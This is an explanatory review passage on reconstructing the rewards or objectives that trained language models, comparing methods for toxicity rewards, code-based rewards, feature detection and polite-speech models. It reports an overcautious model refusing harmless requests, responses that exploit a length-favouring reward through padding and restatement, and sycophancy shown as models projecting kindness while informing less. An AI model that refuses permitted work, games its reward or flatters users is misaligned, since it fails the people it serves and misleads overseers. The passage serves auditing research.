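In one study, the reconstructed reward with the highest accuracy was among the furthest from the true reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to avoid toxic text, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, each with one response from before training and one from after, and treated the later response as preferred. Their "failure-aware" method emphasizes pairs that the reconstructed reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. It identifies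 these pairs either by the small difference between their reward scores or by labels marking which responses are toxic.

They measured the distance between the two rewards after removing differences in level and scale. The distance ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 2. For normally distributed scores with correlation r, it equals √(2(1 − r)), and the rough correlations in the last column come from this formula. AUC is the chance that the reconstructed reward scores a random preferred response above a random rejected one. The max-margin method requires a minimum gap between the two scores in each pair, while the max-entropy method uses a logistic formula like Bradley–Terry's.

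| Method | AUC | Distance from the true reward | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.894 | 0.686 | 0.76 |
| Max-entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 | 0.75 |
| Max-margin, failures from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 | 0.78 |
| Max-entropy, failures from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.80 |
| Max-margin, failures from small margins | 0.898 | 0.850 | 0.64 |
| Max-entropy, failures from small margins | 0.922 | 0.822 | 0.66 |

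The version with the highest AUC also classified 82% of 10,000 online comments correctly, compared with 77% for ordinary max-entropy, but it was further from the true reward than either ordinary method. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but their table shows the opposite.

The method may explain this. When two responses get similar scores, it pushes the scores apart, even if the responses are about equally toxic. It may also push them in the wrong direction, because the method treats the later response as preferred even when it is the more toxic one. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints leave fewer rewards that fit the data. But the reward chosen from this smaller set can still be further from the truth, and a mistaken constraint can exclude the true reward. Labels avoided this problem and improved both measures, but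 they supplied information about toxicity that an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not have.

A reconstructed reward can also train a good agent without resembling the original. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions as Python code from examples of expert behaviour. On four simulated movement tasks, agents trained on this code earned 77% to 98% of the average return of agents trained on the true reward. Anyone can inspect the code, which is an advantage over a neural network. But when training goes badly, the method reshapes the reward to rise steadily along the expert's path. This makes learning easier by changing which steps earn reward, so a high return is not evidence that the code values the same steps as the original.

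### Looking for a known goal or fault

Beigi and colleagues then looked for known faults in their reconstructed rewards. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each reward into features and selected those that contributed unusually strongly to responses known to exploit the reward. For a reward that encouraged long answers, they found 22 such features, which they grouped into verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. Together, these features separated exploitative responses from others with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule based on length.

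Another experiment tested whether the features affected behaviour. In a model that was too cautious, penalising the selected features during further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. This is good evidence that they did. But the method starts from about 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so the experiment shows that it can locate a problem investigators already recognise, and finding an objective that nobody suspects would be harder.

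In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to pursue certain goals, then looked for those goals using a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In each scene, a speaker privately rates a cake or poem from one to five stars and chooses one of eight remarks to make to its maker. The analysis uses these choices to estimate how much weight the speaker gives to informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and projecting a particular balance between honesty and kindness. Another parameter describes that balance.

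When the instructions asked for informative answers, the weight on informing rose, as expected. When they asked the model to make someone feel good, the weight on informing fell, the weight on projecting a balance between informing and kindness rose, and the projected balance shifted towards kindness. The goal did not show up in the weight on making the listener feel good, although that weight did follow the instructions in people given the same goals.

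Murthy and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of sycophancy, in which a model tries to appear kind without giving much weight to the listener's feelings. They may be right, but speakers who want to seem kind often choose the same remarks as speakers who want to be kind, so the analysis may have trouble separating the two weights. The fitted parameters predicted held-out choices with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters, but this does not establish whether the method can separate them. Simulated speakers with known weights could show whether it confuses the two motives. As another test, Murthy and colleagues suggest applying the method to models that other researchers have deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

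### What improved recovery

Conflicts between attributes give the clearest improvement, cutting the number of choices needed in the first example from about 610 to about 70. An experimenter who can write or select the responses can create such conflicts, for instance by pairing a helpful but risky answer with a safe but useless one.

If a population splits evenly between two responses, everyone may be indifferent, or half may firmly prefer each one. Asking the same people the question twice can distinguish these cases, which single answers cannot do. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) simulates 250 questions with a known amount of lasting disagreement and estimates that amount from how strongly repeated answers agree. With answers coded as +1 and −1 and an even split, the covariance between a person's two answers is 0 if everyone answers at random and 1 if everyone has a fixed opinion.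 When the true value is 0.4, an estimate from 32 repeated pairs has a standard error of about 0.16. Repeated answers can therefore reveal disagreement that a single average weight would hide, but estimating it precisely for each question takes many repeats.

Sapora and colleagues chose new data actively. They trained an agent on the current best guess at the reward, added its behaviour to the negative examples, and revised the reward. When the agent exploits a flaw in the guess, its behaviour provides the examples needed to correct that flaw. However, the method treats all of the new behaviour as negative, even when it succeeds, so the revised reward could penalise good behaviour as the agent improves.

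Restricting the weights to relevant dimensions can improve predictions. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) started with 4,096 numerical features of each option, far too many to estimate weights for from one person's choices. A language model proposed reasons for choosing each option, and the researchers condensed these into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. In experiments with 450 and 449 people, restricting the weights to these dimensions predicted new choices better than restricting them to random dimensions. Letting participants correct the inferred preferences improved accuracy further.

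Nobody knew these participants' true weights, so better predictions alone do not show that the estimated weights were more accurate. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their preferences, which is some independent support. But the named dimensions covered only about 14% to 17% of the variation between options for dilemmas and films, and 15 dimensions covered 6% for chatbot responses. If people care about something outside the list, the model will either miss it or attribute its effect to a named dimension that correlates with it.

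Observing the same agent in several environments should also help. Cao and colleagues proved that observing it in two sufficiently different environments is usually enough to determine its reward up to a constant. None of these experiments tested this approach on a language model.

### Planted and ordinary objectives

Plunkett and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between planted weights and those a model already has. They had the fine-tuned models make 100 choices for each of 100 new characters for whom no weights had been planted. The weights the models reported correlated at 0.46 and 0.40 with those estimated from their choices, slightly below the 0.54 and 0.50 for planted weights. After the models were trained on correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70 for existing weights and 0.74 and 0.75 for planted ones.

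Planted weights were a little easier to report than existing weights, even though the researchers estimated the existing weights from twice as many choices per character and the models could partly guess them from common sense about what such characters want. The differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

A bigger difference is that the researchers named the five attributes in both cases. Someone studying an ordinary reward model has to choose which attributes to measure and can easily omit an important one, as the survey of chatbot users omitted length. Planted objectives also tend to be simple. The toxicity reward has one target, but a commercial chatbot learns from many kinds of judgment, and their priorities may change with the request.

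After training on an ordinary objective, a model's priorities also partly reflect what it had learned before. Murthy and colleagues trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets, one that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions and one that emphasises harmlessness. As they had predicted, the first dataset raised the weight on informing more than the second did, and the second generally led to a higher weight on making the listener feel good. But the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset, and the difference between the models persisted throughout training. Contrastive reconstruction avoids this problem by comparing the trained model with its own starting point, but it can recover only the priorities that training added or changed.
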